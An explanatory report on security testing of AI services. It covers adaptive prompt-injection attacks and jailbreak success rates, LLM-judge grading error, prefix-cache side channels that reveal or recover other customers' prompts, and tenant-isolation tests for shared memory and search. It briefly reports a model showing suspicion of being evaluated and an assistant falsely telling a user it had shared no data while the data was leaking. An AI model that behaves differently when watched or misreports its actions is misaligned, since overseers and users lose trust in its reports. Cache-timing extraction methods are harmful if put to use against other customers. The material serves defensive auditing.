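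Most of the defences failed over 90% of the time. Two that rearrange the prompt to emphasise the user's real request let through as few as 1% of fixed attacks but over 95% of adaptive ones. Against a model trained to resist injections, the attack success rate rose from 2% with fixed attacks to 96% with adaptive ones. The adaptive attack also succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of four separate detectors, and 71% of the time against the fourth. On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while the human participants collectively succeeded in all of them.

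These numbers are closer to a worst case than to a forecast. The attackers had a lot of computing power, and some saw a detector's confidence score, which an ordinary customer might not. It also helped them to know how a defence worked. One defence reruns the model without the user's request to check whether it still takes the same actions. The attack succeeded 76% of the time without knowledge of that design and 95% with it. The comparison of people with software doesn't prove that people are better attackers, because the human side had hundreds of people.

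Shade falls between fixed and fully adaptive attacks. Gray Swan trains it on the test scenarios against earlier Claude models, then runs it unchanged against the newer ones. For the Fable 5.1 tests, Gray Swan also built a stronger version, trained for longer and on more varied attacks. The table compares the two versions on the same 40 scenarios, with thinking on and probes off.

| Model | Original Shade: attempts, scenarios | Stronger Shade: attempts, scenarios |
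|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26%, 31 | 56.87%, 38 |
| Fable 5 | 9.70%, 31 | 86.87%, 40 |
| Opus 5 | 2.68%, 27 | 90.93%, 40 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.3%, 7 | 19.47%, 36 |

Opus 5 appeared more than three times as robust as Fable 5.1 against the original attacker, but it was the worst of the four models against the stronger one. The scenarios were the same, so the first ranking reflected how well that particular attacker suited each model. Fable 5.1's result again depends heavily on its fallback to Opus 4.8. No attack succeeded on the 2,826 requests Fable 5.1 answered itself, and every successful attack was on a request answered by Opus 4.8.

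Against the stronger attacker, the probes cut the share of attempts that succeeded on Fable 5.1 from 56.87% to 12.80%, but the number of broken scenarios fell only from 38 to 36. Anthropic considers this a highly permissive test, since real attackers seldom know the target deployment and repeated attempts make detection more likely. That is fair, but the point about detection holds only if somebody is watching for repeated attempts, so operators who rely on it should also test their monitoring.

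### Grading the replies

Some tests take little judgment to grade. In a leak test, software can search account B's replies for the exact canary, and in many injection tests it can check whether the agent deleted the file or sent the email. Replies to harmful requests are harder to grade because they may contain a warning, a partial answer or a wrong answer stated confidently. Human graders are slow and expensive, so most large tests use another language model as the judge.

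A judge can make two kinds of mistake. A false positive counts a harmless reply as a success for the attacker, and a false negative misses a real success. Testers can correct for both if people grade a sample of the replies as well. The sample gives the judge's sensitivity, which is the share of real successes that it flags, and its specificity, which is the share of harmless replies that it clears. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies a correction from 1978:

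true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If a judge with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity flags 120 of 1,000 replies (12%) as successful attacks, the corrected success rate is (0.12 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.07 / 0.85, or about 8.2%. At that rate, 82 real successes would produce about 74 correct flags and 918 harmless replies would produce about 46 false ones, for a total of 120. Although the judge would grade about 95% of all replies correctly, more than a third of its flags would be false.

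The accuracy of the correction depends on the graded sample. If the 95% specificity came from 100 harmless replies, the real figure could plausibly be between 89% and 98%, and the corrected success rate between about 1% and 11%. When real successes are rare, most of the hand-grading should therefore be used to measure the judge's false-positive rate.

Repeated attempts also make a false alarm more likely. If a judge wrongly flags 5% of harmless replies and the attacker has 20 tries, about 64% of safe scenarios will appear to break, assuming the errors are independent. A person should read at least one flagged reply from every scenario before the tester reports that scenario as broken.

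*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared the verdicts of four automatic judges with human grades for 6,642 replies from four open models under several attacks. On average, the judges did only slightly better than chance. One of the attacks, Best-of-N, sends up to 10,000 slightly altered versions of a request and keeps the reply that looks most harmful. Much of its apparent success came from false positives.

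The result is less serious than it sounds, because the sample contained only replies that another automatic judge had already flagged, which left out the plain refusals that are easy to grade. The weakness still matters because the remaining replies determine the success rate. The researchers suggest multiplying the reported rate by the judge's precision, the share of its flags that are correct. In the example above, this gives 7.4% rather than 8.2%, because it doesn't add back the real successes that the judge missed.

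Crude judges can be less accurate. Halder and colleagues got higher success rates when they counted every reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success than when they used a model judge. Encoded replies and replies in other languages are also harder to grade because the judge has to interpret them first.

Even a perfect judge needs a definition of success. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) counts partial successes as successes in its binary grading. The human graders in *A Coin Flip for Safety* counted a reply as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if its instructions would not work. This criterion is reasonable for testing whether safeguards hold, but it overstates how much help an attacker gets. Red teams should specify in writing, in advance, how to grade partial and useless answers.

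### A setting that changed without notice

Even with a good attacker and a good judge, a test can measure the wrong configuration of a model. Many models can "think", or write out reasoning before they answer, and testers often report results with thinking on and off. For earlier system cards, Gray Swan had labelled some runs of Claude 5 models "without thinking" when thinking was on. The test software had left the setting blank, and the API's defaults had changed so that a blank setting turned thinking on.

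In the corrected computer-use results, Opus 5 failed in 0.18% of attempts with thinking and 3.57% without it. In the stronger coding test, it failed slightly more often with thinking, so nobody could have corrected the old figures by estimating the effect. Testers should set every option explicitly, even when they want the default, and confirm from the response records that the service applied it.

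### When success rates can be compared

Success rates from different papers can mislead a buyer choosing between two models, because the papers may have allowed different numbers of attempts. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines an earlier study in which one attack scored 89% and another 31% on the same model. The study sampled 392 replies per request for the first attack and selected the best, but sampled only one for the second. If a request has a 1% chance of success per try, at least one of 392 independent tries will succeed about 98% of the time.

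Chouldechova and colleagues sent harmful requests with no jailbreak to an older Llama model, 50 times each, with the randomness of its replies turned up. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply counted as a success. Another study had reported 88% for the best specialised jailbreak on that model with a similar budget, and under 60% for most of the others. The two studies used different judges, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that much of the jailbreaks' success came from repeated attempts. Anyone who claims that an encoding or a translation weakens a safeguard should also try the plain English request the same number of times.

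The success rate also depends on which requests are tested. One set of supposedly harmful prompts included a question about how to use adult dating apps successfully. Of ten prompts about politics in the same set, the researchers thought only one clearly broke OpenAI's policy. A model that answers such questions gets a high "attack success rate" without doing anything wrong.

Attack success rates for two models may not be comparable even when the same judge grades both. In one example from *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), attacks succeed half the time on each of two systems and the judge is 80% accurate on both, yet the expected measured success rates are 60% and 46%. This happens if, for instance, the judge catches 90% of real successes and wrongly flags 30% of harmless replies on the first system, but catches 76% and wrongly flags 16% on the second. The paper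 recommends that evaluators justify applying one set of judge error rates to several models, and warns that when two models are close, a small remaining bias can lead evaluators to rank the wrong one first.

*Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), a Cisco study of commercial models, found that the models ranked differently when tested with single messages than with longer conversations. A benchmark can also change while keeping the same name. On Gray Swan's injection benchmark, Opus 5's attack success rate at 15 attempts was 2.0% in The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* but 4.8% in the Fable 5.1 system card, whose version of the benchmark added nine scenarios and 670 attacks.

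The safest comparisons come from a single test that changes one thing at a time, such as the Shade runs with probes on and off. Two models are comparable if they are tested on the same scenarios, with the same budget and equally well-prepared attackers, and if the tester has measured the judge's errors on each model. Even then, the results may not carry over to ordinary use. Help Net Security reports that suspicion of being evaluated appeared more often in Fable 5.2's output than in that of earlier Claude models, and Anthropic says this makes Fable 5.2's behaviour outside tests harder to predict.

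## Testing whether a shared cache reveals another customer's prompts

Testing a shared prefix cache requires no judge, because the evidence is a response time or a token count. If strangers share a cache with Mira's company, they can infer from an unusually fast or cheap reply that somebody recently sent the same text they did. They never see her prompts or the assistant's answers, but they can confirm that a particular contract is under review and, under much narrower conditions, work out text they did not already have.

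### How a prefix cache works

For each token in a prompt, the model computes lists of numbers called keys and values. When it processes a later token, it compares that token with the earlier keys to determine which earlier tokens are relevant, then uses their values. Engineers call these lists tensors and the stored collection a KV cache.

During prefill, the model computes the keys and values for the whole prompt and produces the first token of its reply. It then generates the rest one token at a time. A prefix cache keeps the prompt's keys and values after the request ends, so a later request with the same opening can skip that part of prefill.

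A server can reuse cached results only where two prompts match from the first token, because each token's keys and values depend on everything before it. *I Know What You Asked*, a paper by Wu, Zhang and colleagues from the 2025 NDSS security conference, gives the example of "I enjoy coding" and "I enjoy debugging", which can share the results for the first two words. If only one of them began with "Today", the server could reuse nothing.

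Servers compare prompts in blocks of tokens. vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running models, uses blocks of 16 (Sun and Xiao, 2026, *Where the Savings Go*). It computes a fingerprint for each block from the block's tokens and the previous block's fingerprint. When a prompt arrives, vLLM looks up its fingerprints in order and stops at the first one missing from the cache. If two prompts share only their first 100 tokens, the first six blocks (96 tokens) match, and the model recomputes everything from token 97 onward.

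On a cache hit, the model still writes a new reply rather than returning someone else's answer, but the first token arrives sooner and the input may cost less. Sun and colleagues assume in their cost estimates that reading a cached token costs a tenth of the normal input price. Some providers report the number of cached tokens with each response, so customers can check the discount and see whether a hit occurred.

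### What a hit gives away

Providers keep cache entries for about five minutes to 24 hours, so a hit means somebody sent the text within that time. It does not identify the customer, although a cache shared by three companies leaves few candidates.

Sun and colleagues describe several uses for this test. Someone who has obtained a company's confidential system prompt could confirm that it is in use, and someone offered a supposedly leaked prompt could check whether it is genuine. It also works for long documents, so a rival with a copy of a draft contract could learn that another customer is processing it.

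Services usually cache only prompts above a minimum length, which was 256 or 1,024 tokens on the routes in that study. This doesn't always protect short private messages, because coding agents put long public instructions before the user's request, and those instructions count towards the minimum. In 17 public prompts from Claude Code, Cursor and OpenCode, the part that anyone could reproduce exactly was 1,559 to 8,794 tokens long.

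### The four-request audit

Sun and colleagues test for cache sharing by sending four requests from two accounts that the tester controls. The tester generates two long random texts, P and P′, which nobody can have sent before, and records how many cached tokens the service reports for each request.

1. Account A sends P. The count should be zero, since P is new.
2. Account B sends P. This request tests for sharing.
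3. Account A sends P again, to check that the service cached it at all.
4. Account B sends P′, to check that the service does not report hits on text that nobody has sent.

Suppose P is 2,000 tokens long and a repeat reports h = 1,920 cached tokens, because this invented service counts in blocks of 128. The main possible results are:

| Cached tokens in the four responses | Interpretation |
|---|---|
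| [0, h, h, 0] | Sharing: B read an entry that A's request had created |
| [0, 0, h, 0] | Controlled miss: the cache worked for A, but B got no hit |
| [0, 0, 0, 0] | Uninformative: nothing shows that the service cached P |
| [0, h, h, h] | Uninformative: B gets hits even on new text |

The third request serves the same purpose as having account A retrieve its own canary. If it doesn't hit the cache, B's result of zero may only mean that the service never stored P, deleted it early or sent the requests to different machines.

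A controlled miss is still weaker evidence than a hit, because B's request can itself create an entry for P. If A's first request failed to create one, A's repeat might read B's entry, and the counts would be [0, 0, h, 0] even though the two accounts share a cache. After a miss, testers should therefore repeat the test several times, with a new P each time because the old one may still be in the cache.

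The tester should also turn off automatic retries and check that the same model answered all four requests. Limiting each reply to one token keeps the cost low. The OpenRouter tests that the researchers kept took 156 requests and cost about 66 cents.

### What providers have changed since 2024

Where a service reports no token counts, testers have to rely on response times, which vary for many reasons besides caching. To account for this, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, collected 250 response times where they expected cache hits and 250 where they expected misses, using prompts of 5,000 random letters. They then tested whether the two sets differed by more than chance would explain, with a significance threshold of one in 100 million. One test could use 34 million tokens, which cost less than $9 on the cheap models they chose.

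In September and October 2024, researchers tested 17 providers and found caching at eight. Seven of those shared the cache across all users: Azure, Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, OpenAI, Perplexity and Replicate. At OpenAI and Azure, the sharing affected an embedding model, which turns text into numbers for search, and the researchers detected it only when the "victim" sent each prompt 25 times. OpenAI's chat model shared its cache only within an organisation, as its documentation said.

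The seven-provider figure is now out of date. After Gu and colleagues reported their results, at least five providers made changes, such as ending cache sharing between organisations or correcting their documentation. OpenAI fixed its embedding model before the paper came out. Since 2024, Anthropic has moved the cache boundary on its own API from the organisation to the workspace. As Sun and colleagues read the rules in August 2026, caches were still separated by organisation at OpenAI and for customers using Anthropic's models through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud. Google's Gemini separated them by project.

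Documented rules still need testing. At a provider the researchers do not name, two separate teams sent the same routing identifier, and the second team's cached-token count rose 832 above a background of 128. The researchers did not vary the identifier, so they could not establish what caused the rise.

A timing test that finds no difference does not prove that customers' caches are separate. Gu and colleagues could see from DeepSeek's token counts that they were getting cache hits, yet hits and misses took about the same time. The counts also showed that DeepSeek did not share the cache between users, which a tester could not have learned from timing alone.

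### How relays put customers back together

Providers now mostly keep organisations' caches separate, but a relay can undo this by using one credential for several customers. When Sun and colleagues put two customers behind one OpenAI credential, all five open-source gateways showed cache sharing, with cached-token counts of [0, 1408, 1408, 0]. Every gateway also showed sharing with Anthropic, where the customer has to request caching, with cache hits of 1,066 to 1,074 tokens.

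Buying more credentials does not help unless the operator assigns them to customers. Three of the gateways choose a credential separately for each request, so a customer's prompts gradually spread to every credential's cache. Each added credential then adds a cache where another customer might find those prompts.

A single product can also separate customers for some models but not for others. The gateway Sub2API, for example, has separate code for different model families. Its general OpenAI code let one customer read another's cache, while its code for Grok, xAI's model, kept customers apart by giving each a separate label. Separation can fail in a chain of relays too. In one test, an outer relay preserved the customer's identity, but an inner relay overwrote it and the cache was shared again. A tester therefore has to check every route a request might take, including backup routes.

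The researchers selected the 28 commercial chat models that appeared in OpenRouter's daily top 50 during one week in July and August 2026. They found cache reads between accounts on at least one route for 12 models and a controlled miss for one. Eleven gave inconclusive results, and four went untested. The 12 models carried 33.7% of the 28 models' tokens, or 7.1% of all OpenRouter traffic.

Those percentages measure how popular the affected models are, so the problem is not confined to obscure models. It does not follow that a third of requests were exposed, because the same model can run over several routes and the test used only one pair of accounts.

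On one OpenRouter route, the researchers also tested whether the relay's shared credential caused the hits. B got hits in all five trials when OpenRouter supplied the credential, and in none of five when each customer supplied their own. If the provider had been sharing one cache among all its customers, the hits would have continued with separate credentials. Switching to customers' own credentials also changes other things, such as routing, so the comparison does not fully isolate the effect of the shared credential.

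Large relays cannot easily give every customer a separate cache. OpenAI creates additional organisations only on request, and Anthropic allows at most 100 workspaces per organisation, so a relay with one Anthropic organisation and more than 100 customers must put some of them in the same workspace.

### Recovering text that the attacker does not have

In principle, a cache can also reveal unknown text. An attacker who knows the start of a prompt adds a guess at the next token and looks for a slightly longer match. If there is one, the attacker keeps the guess and moves on to the next token.

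Gu and colleagues tried to use response times to recover prompts token by token, but failed. They could not reliably detect the time saved by a single extra cached token. The match must also be exact, so after one wrong guess, all later guesses fail too. Repeating a measurement is difficult because the attacker's own guess enters the cache and may cause the next hit.

Sun and colleagues succeeded once, using token counts on a commercial relay's route to a Grok model. The secret was a sequence of eight words that the researchers had planted, each from a known list of four. Their guesses also added entries to the cache, so they ran the same guesses on a second text that the "victim" had never sent and compared the counts. The right word raised the difference by exactly one token, and the researchers identified all eight words correctly.

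There were 4⁸ = 65,536 possible sequences, so the secret held 16 bits, slightly less than a random five-digit code. For *n* words with *a* candidates each, the full procedure needs 2 + 2*n*(3*a* + 4) requests. Two requests create the victim's entry. Each word then takes three requests per candidate plus four checks, and the researchers repeat all of these requests without the victim to confirm that the signal disappears. With *n* = 8 and *a* = 4, that makes 258 requests, which took about 54 seconds. With 2,048 candidates per word instead of four, the procedure would need 98,370. A real attacker could skip some of the checks but would make more mistakes.

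The attack also depends on how precisely the service reports its counts. Of 11 Grok models on one relay, only one consistently reported counts in single-token steps, and two reported them in blocks of 128. Routing also caused problems. In two longer trials with eight candidates per word, the correct word stood out at every position tested, but in each trial one request for a wrong word missed the cache, and the researchers stopped, as their rules required. They found no stable commercial setting in which they could recover arbitrary text.

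Wu and colleagues report far higher success, but in a laboratory. They attacked SGLang, another program for running models, which at the time served the waiting request with the longest cached match first. A correct guess was therefore answered before incorrect ones, and the attacker could identify it from the order of the replies. With no prior knowledge, the attacker fully or partly recovered 95% of prompts, and 81% of the text on average. The attacker also fully or partly recovered 98% of hidden templates and 99% of the details that users had typed into a known template.

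Knowing the template greatly reduced the number of requests the attacker needed. For a health prompt with blanks for gender, age, weight and height, the attacker recovered all four values with 60 requests. Recovering the word fragment "Frank" from a question about the Frankish Kingdom took 4,093 requests without background knowledge and 24 with it. An application that puts every user's details in the same template is therefore at more risk than a general chatbot.

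The laboratory conditions favoured the attacker. The researchers ran one model on one graphics processor (GPU) and measured these rates with a single simulated victim. The attacker generated guesses with a copy of the same model. In a public cloud, the attacker's request might go to a different machine from the victim's, which the study did not test. Even in the laboratory, the length of recovered text fell once there were more than 200 users, because new entries pushed old ones out of memory. At the rate the researchers assumed, 200 users together send less than one request per second.

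### What happens on a busy server

Other customers' traffic makes timing attacks harder. In September 2026, Abu Bakar measured this effect on a vLLM server while real users were also using it (*Characterizing Contention-Induced Reliability Collapse in KV-Cache Timing Side Channels*). With no added traffic, the gap between the average times for cache hits and misses was 0.78 standard deviations. Two programs sending extra requests reduced it to 0.21. Running four or eight programs made no further detectable difference.

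A second measure is the chance that a randomly chosen hit is faster than a randomly chosen miss, where 50% means timing doesn't help tell them apart. It was 65% with no added traffic, 53% when extra requests overlapped with about 61% of the measuring time, and 57% when the overlap was nearly complete. The rise from 53% to 57% may have occurred because steady traffic disturbs the measurements less than intermittent traffic.

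Repeating the measurement has limited benefit. Abu Bakar calculates that a majority vote over nine measurements would be right about 90% of the time with no added traffic, but only 56% at 61% overlap. A real attacker would also face the problem Gu and colleagues described, which is that the first attempt puts the text into the cache.

The signal dropped in the same way on a vLLM system with two GPUs, but tests on SGLang were inconclusive. *CacheSolidarity* (Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues, 2026) also found that heavy traffic and faster GPUs hide the difference, while longer shared text and larger models make it easier to see. A leak test on a quiet server with a long prompt is therefore close to a worst case, and testers should report it as such.

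Relying on traffic for protection would still be a mistake, and Abu Bakar explicitly does not recommend it. Noise in response times does not affect a reported token count. When Sun and colleagues looked back at 380 response times from their relay tests, timing was barely better than guessing, even though the token counts had shown clear hits.

Timing can also work on a busy server if the attacker measures the requests waiting behind the one that may hit the cache. Sun and Xiao, who also worked on the relay study, point out that a hit speeds up those requests too. A server works in steps, and in each step it takes waiting requests in order until it has filled a fixed number of tokens, 2,048 by default on their test machine. A request that hits the cache takes up less of that limit, so the requests behind it are processed sooner. On an idle server, a hit of 1,024 tokens made all 16 requests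 behind it finish 68 to 69 milliseconds earlier.

The attacker sends small requests before and after the one that tests for the text, and notes the step in which each one finishes. Sun and Xiao score the attack by its advantage, which is the chance of answering "cached" when the text is in the cache minus the chance of that answer when it is not. Perfect answers score 1 and random guesses score 0. With recorded commercial traffic at a quarter and half of the server's capacity, the test request's response time gave an advantage of at most 0.19 for a 1,024-token text. The surrounding requests gave an advantage of at least 0.98 in the two main runs.

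This finding does not contradict Abu Bakar, who measured only the response time of the test request. The attack works best if no other request arrives during the attacker's burst, which in one typical case means sending 51 requests within about 76 milliseconds. When the researchers spread traffic evenly over four servers, each with its own cache, the advantage of a single attempt fell to between 0.02 and 0.11. They did not test a commercial service.

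False alarms are also a problem when few of the candidate texts are in the cache. The researchers estimate that if one in 1,000 is there, a positive answer may be right only 14% of the time, despite the high advantage. The method suits an attacker who has good reason to suspect a particular text, but works poorly for searching through thousands.

Confirming a known text through a relay that reports token counts is therefore the most practical of these attacks, because it takes a few cheap requests and no special timing. Reading another customer's unknown prompt on a commercial service is much harder, and none of these studies did it.

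### Separating customers, and what it costs

The most reliable defence is to give each customer a separate cache. An operator who controls the server can do this simply by adding a salt, a value unique to each customer, to the first block's fingerprint. Each fingerprint depends on the one before, so all later fingerprints also differ between customers, but each customer can still reuse their own cached text.

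A relay that depends on another company's servers has fewer options. The strongest is to give each customer a separate organisation or workspace, where enough are available. Sun and colleagues had one gateway compute a secret label for each customer and send it to OpenAI in a field that affects caching. Cache hits between customers fell from three in three trials to none in three, and customers still got hits on their own prompts. However, OpenAI describes the field as an aid to routing and does not promise that it keeps customers apart, so a future update could remove the protection.

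Gu and colleagues expected separate caches to cost little, because different users rarely send prompts with the same long opening. Coding agents have weakened that argument, since thousands of customers may now send prompts that open with the same public instructions. To estimate the cost, Sun and colleagues replayed 5,713 requests from real chatbot conversations, adding public agent instructions to the start of each. Completely separating the caches multiplied the modelled input cost by 2.29 to 3.14.

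A compromise cut the increase to between 1.7% and 2.5%. Customers share the cache for the public instructions, and the relay inserts the customer's label just before the first private token. An attacker can then learn at most that somebody uses a particular public tool. The boundary between public and private text has to line up with the blocks in which the service reports its counts, or a few private tokens may end up in a shared block. The protection also depends on the operator never marking private text as public, so retrieved documents, memories and tool output all have to go on the private side.

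### Sharing selectively or hiding the hits

Other defences try to keep more of the savings by deciding automatically what customers may share. CacheSolidarity, built by Pennas and colleagues, records who created each block. It lets another customer reuse the block once, then flags it and restricts later reuse. They report up to 70% more reuse and 30% lower delay than with separate caches.

That first reuse is enough for an attacker with a single question. Sun and Xiao ran the system with its protection permanently on and detected the first hit with an advantage of about 0.98. The flags also leaked information, because a flag left by a victim's request changes how much of a later request hits the cache. Reading the flags gave an advantage of 0.97 to 0.98.

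SafeKV keeps new text private until a detector decides that it is not sensitive. According to Abu Bakar, its designers report an average success rate above 94% against attacks, and on one large model they cut the extra delay before the first token from about 50% to 12%. But readers can learn little from an average about the text that the detector lets through, and harmless text can reveal something private. In a test by Sun and Xiao, a victim asked private questions of an assistant that looked up passages in public Wikipedia articles, and the choice of passage depended on the question. An attacker who knew when the victim asked could tell which of four passages the assistant had retrieved first in 97% of cases on an idle server and 85% at half capacity.

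A provider can also hide cache hits by delaying fast replies until they take as long as misses, as Gu and colleagues suggested. Customers then get no faster replies from the cache, but the provider still saves computing time. If the server uses that time to start the next request sooner, though, the requests queued behind a hit still finish early. Sun and Xiao could detect hits from the timing of those requests with an advantage of 0.96 to 0.99.

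Random delays have to be very long to hide cache hits. KVGov, an earlier proposal, added noise with a standard deviation of 20 milliseconds, which left the advantage above 0.98 for hits of 1,024 tokens or more on an idle server. Cutting the advantage to 0.1 required an average delay of 0.15 to 4.9 seconds on every response, depending on the length of the hit. Caching saves only a fraction of a second, so few customers would accept a delay of several seconds to keep it.

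Reporting token counts less precisely has a similar weakness, because an attacker can still confirm a known text. A match of 1,000 tokens would show up clearly even in coarse counts. Coarse counts do make unknown text harder to recover. In one simulation, the attacker could identify all 192 words when the count was exact, but only 16 or 17 when it was reported in steps of eight tokens.

Sun and Xiao prove that these difficulties have a common cause. If other people's text makes a customer's replies faster, the customer can measure the speed and learn something about the text. They show that the benefit an ordinary customer can get from text written by k other accounts is at most roughly k times the leakage the provider allows, so customers get no benefit if the provider allows no leakage. The provider could keep the savings for itself by releasing every response exactly when it would have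 arrived without sharing, but it would have to leave the server idle in between and add a safety margin to many steps.

They therefore recommend separate caches wherever customers need isolation, with the boundary set by whichever layer can identify the customers. If an application reaches the provider through a single account, its developer has to pass on a label for each user, or at least for each company, because nobody downstream can otherwise tell them apart.

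After an operator adds such a separation, the tester should run the four requests again on every route. The result should be [0, 0, h, 0]. If A's repeat also misses, the operator may simply have switched off the cache, which is safe but expensive. The tester should then make B's credential fail and check that the relay does not silently use A's. In a simulation by Sun and colleagues, all five gateways passed this test once each customer had an exclusive credential. The researchers' first configuration of one gateway, MetaAPI, did not keep customers apart because a broad rule about which models a customer could use overrode the narrower rule about which credential to use.

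## Testing for leaks through shared tools, storage and access controls

Giving each tenant a separate cache closes only one path for leaks. Tenants may also share a document index, a pool of agent memory, or a service that delivers software to the environments where their code runs. A leak through any of these can expose the data itself, whereas a cache hit mostly confirms text the attacker already has.

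### Why asking the chatbot is a weak test

The easiest test is to log in to account B and ask the assistant what other customers have been discussing, but neither answer is strong evidence. If the assistant produces a company name and an invoice number, it may have invented them, and only a canary can show otherwise. If it refuses, the refusal comes from the model and doesn't show whether the layers beneath it leak. In the llama.cpp tests by Ibrahim and colleagues, Phi-4 almost never repeated the other client's secret, even though the server had restored that client's conversation every time.

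An assistant's description of its own behaviour is unreliable. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) describes a hidden path from ChatGPT's code-running environment to the internet. The researchers demonstrated it with a custom GPT, a version of ChatGPT set up for one job, that acted as a personal doctor. A user uploaded lab results and asked whether the assistant had shared any data externally. It answered confidently that it had not, according to Security MEA's *ChatGPT Data‑Leak Flaw Forces Rethink of AI Vendor Security*, while an attacker's server was receiving the patient's identity and the assistant's medical assessment. The data went to the attacker's server, not to another customer, but a tester who relied on the assistant's word would miss either kind of leak.

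### An order of work

A better test starts with a list of every component that two tenants share. The operator can get this list from the system's design documents, but an outsider has to infer it from product features such as file uploads, code execution, email connections and memory. Each component needs its own canary and its own method for detecting that canary.

| Shared component | What the tester plants from account A | What the tester does from account B |
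|---|---|---|
| Objects with identifiers (chats, files, memories) | A canary in a private object | Requests that object by its identifier, using B's login |
| Retrieval index | A canary in a realistic document | Searches for the document's own wording |
| Code sandboxes and the services they can reach | A canary wherever A's sandbox can write | Looks in the same place from B's sandbox |
| Connectors to email, drives and other apps | A canary in a test mailbox that only A has connected | Gives B's agent an email task and checks whose mailbox it opened |
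| Shared agent memory | A canary fact or a harmless preference | Gives the agent an ordinary task on the same subject in a new session |
| Connections between servers | A different canary in each of many simultaneous requests | Checks that every reply contains only its own canary |

The tester then takes each component through the same steps:

1. Account A plants the canary and retrieves it.
2. Account B looks for it and should find nothing.
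3. A shares the object with B. B should now find the canary, which confirms that B's way of looking works.
4. A withdraws access and adds a second canary to the object. B looks again from a new session.
5. A deletes the object, and both accounts look once more.

If B finds the second canary in step 4, B still has access to the object. If B finds only the first, a copy made while B had permission has survived, perhaps in a search index or a stored summary. B was once entitled to read that copy, so the operator should decide before the test whether keeping it counts as a failure. If the product doesn't allow sharing between organisations, the tester can run steps 3 and 4 with two users in the same organisation.

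These repeats are worthwhile because *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others*, a 2026 review, found that deletion, redaction and access controls did not always work consistently for different users of a shared memory. Long conversations are another weak point, because the service may check permission only when it first fetches a document, even though the text stays in the conversation.

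This list excludes databases left open to the internet, because anyone who finds the address of one can read it without an account. A scan of the operator's public addresses will find such a database sooner than a canary test will. An operator needs both tests, since a service may separate its customers perfectly at login and still leave a backup of all their chats on an open server.

### Missing ownership checks

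When a user opens a saved chat, the browser sends the server the chat's identifier. The server should check that the login is valid and that this user may open this chat. Programmers sometimes leave out the second check, a flaw known as an insecure direct object reference.

Sandeep Hodkasia, founder of the security company AppSecure, reported an access-control flaw in Meta's chatbot, Meta AI, in December 2024. The chatbot let users edit a prompt to get a new answer, and its servers gave each prompt and answer a number. By changing the number, Hodkasia could get a stranger's prompt and the reply to it, because the servers did not check whether they belonged to the user requesting them. The numbers were easy to guess, so an attacker could have collected many people's prompts automatically. Meta fixed the flaw in January 2025.

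The Lovable problem described earlier, reported in April 2026, seems to have been similar, but it was harder to classify because of the dispute over what strangers were meant to see. One project can contain several kinds of data that different people are allowed to see. A tester should therefore put a separate canary in the published application, the source code and the chat, and compare who can see each one with the agreed list of who may see it.

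Testers can look for this flaw safely by copying the identifier of an object in account A and requesting it while logged in as account B. They should never try neighbouring numbers, which could return a real person's chat. They should also try to edit, delete and export A's object from account B, since each operation may run through different code.

An access check can also be too coarse. Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, tested MemClaw, a live memory service whose vendor employs some of them. MemClaw divides each tenant's agents into groups, and an agent needs a trust level of at least 2 to read another group's memories. The service correctly identified the agent making each request, but the code that fetched a memory by its identifier checked only the tenant. An agent with trust level 1 could therefore read another group's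 memory, although the separation between tenants held.

The vendor fixed the flaw the next day. In a retest, agents at level 1 failed in all 36 attempts to read across groups, while agents at level 2 succeeded in all 36. The level 2 results rule out a repair that simply blocked everyone, which the level 1 results alone could not.

In a larger test, all 164 requests for a memory that the requesting agent should not see also succeeded. The researchers rightly did not count these as violations, because they had used a key that is meant to give access to everything in the tenant. A test of access controls has to use an ordinary user's credential.

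*memorywire* (2026), a proposed common format for agent memory, includes a stricter check. When someone approves or rejects a memory, the database changes it only if the memory's identifier, owner and current state all match. Any mismatch returns the same generic error, so an attacker can't learn which identifiers exist by comparing "not yours" with "not found". Testers can check for this leak by using account B to request A's object and then an identifier that does not exist, and comparing the two errors. However, everyone who uses the review screen shares one login token, so the check separates the agents' memories but not the people who manage them.

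### Searches that ignore permission

A search index needs the same check, but on every result. Arceo and Narsing (2026), in *Securing the Agent*, point out that search software ranks documents by relevance, which has nothing to do with who may read them. If a competitor's contract is the best match for Mira's question, an unfiltered search will put it at the top. They define a secure search as one that returns only documents satisfying two conditions:

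relevance(q, d) > θ and P(u, d) = permit

Here q is the query, d the document, u the user, θ the minimum relevance and P the permission rule. In their tests of a shared index, searches without the permission condition leaked another tenant's data in 98–100% of attempts, which is unsurprising because nothing separated the tenants' data. Adding the condition eliminated the leaks with negligible slowdown.

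Filtering results after a search can hide a user's own documents. Suppose a search fetches the five best matches from all tenants and then removes those the user may not read. If all five belong to other tenants, the search leaks nothing, but it also returns nothing, even if Mira's own invoice ranked sixth. The problem grows with the number of documents. Filtering during the search avoids this, so Arceo and Narsing recommend databases that support it. A tester who gets an empty result should check that account B can still find its own documents.

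In some products, the customer's own software decides which tools to call and when, so a modified version could skip the permission check on a search. Testers should therefore send searches directly to the service as well as through the assistant. Tools can also leak data if they run with the agent's credentials instead of the user's, because the agent may be allowed to read much more than the user is.

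Margalit and colleagues also tested MemClaw's search, again within one tenant. They set up four groups of six agents. One agent in each group stored two secrets, each containing a canary: one for the whole group and one for itself alone. All 24 agents then searched for all eight secrets using the secrets' own wording, for a total of 192 searches. In 28 of these, the agent was entitled to the secret. The search also returned the secret in 72 (44%) of the 164 cases where the agent was not entitled to it.

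In another experiment in the same study, agents from outside a group searched for its facts 80 times and found none. That experiment alone would have made the search look sound. The study also found that three of 120 searches by authorised agents had still not found the right memory after 30 seconds, because similar memories ranked higher. Account B may miss a canary for the same reason, so one failed search is weak evidence of separation. The tester should repeat the search with several wordings and several canaries.

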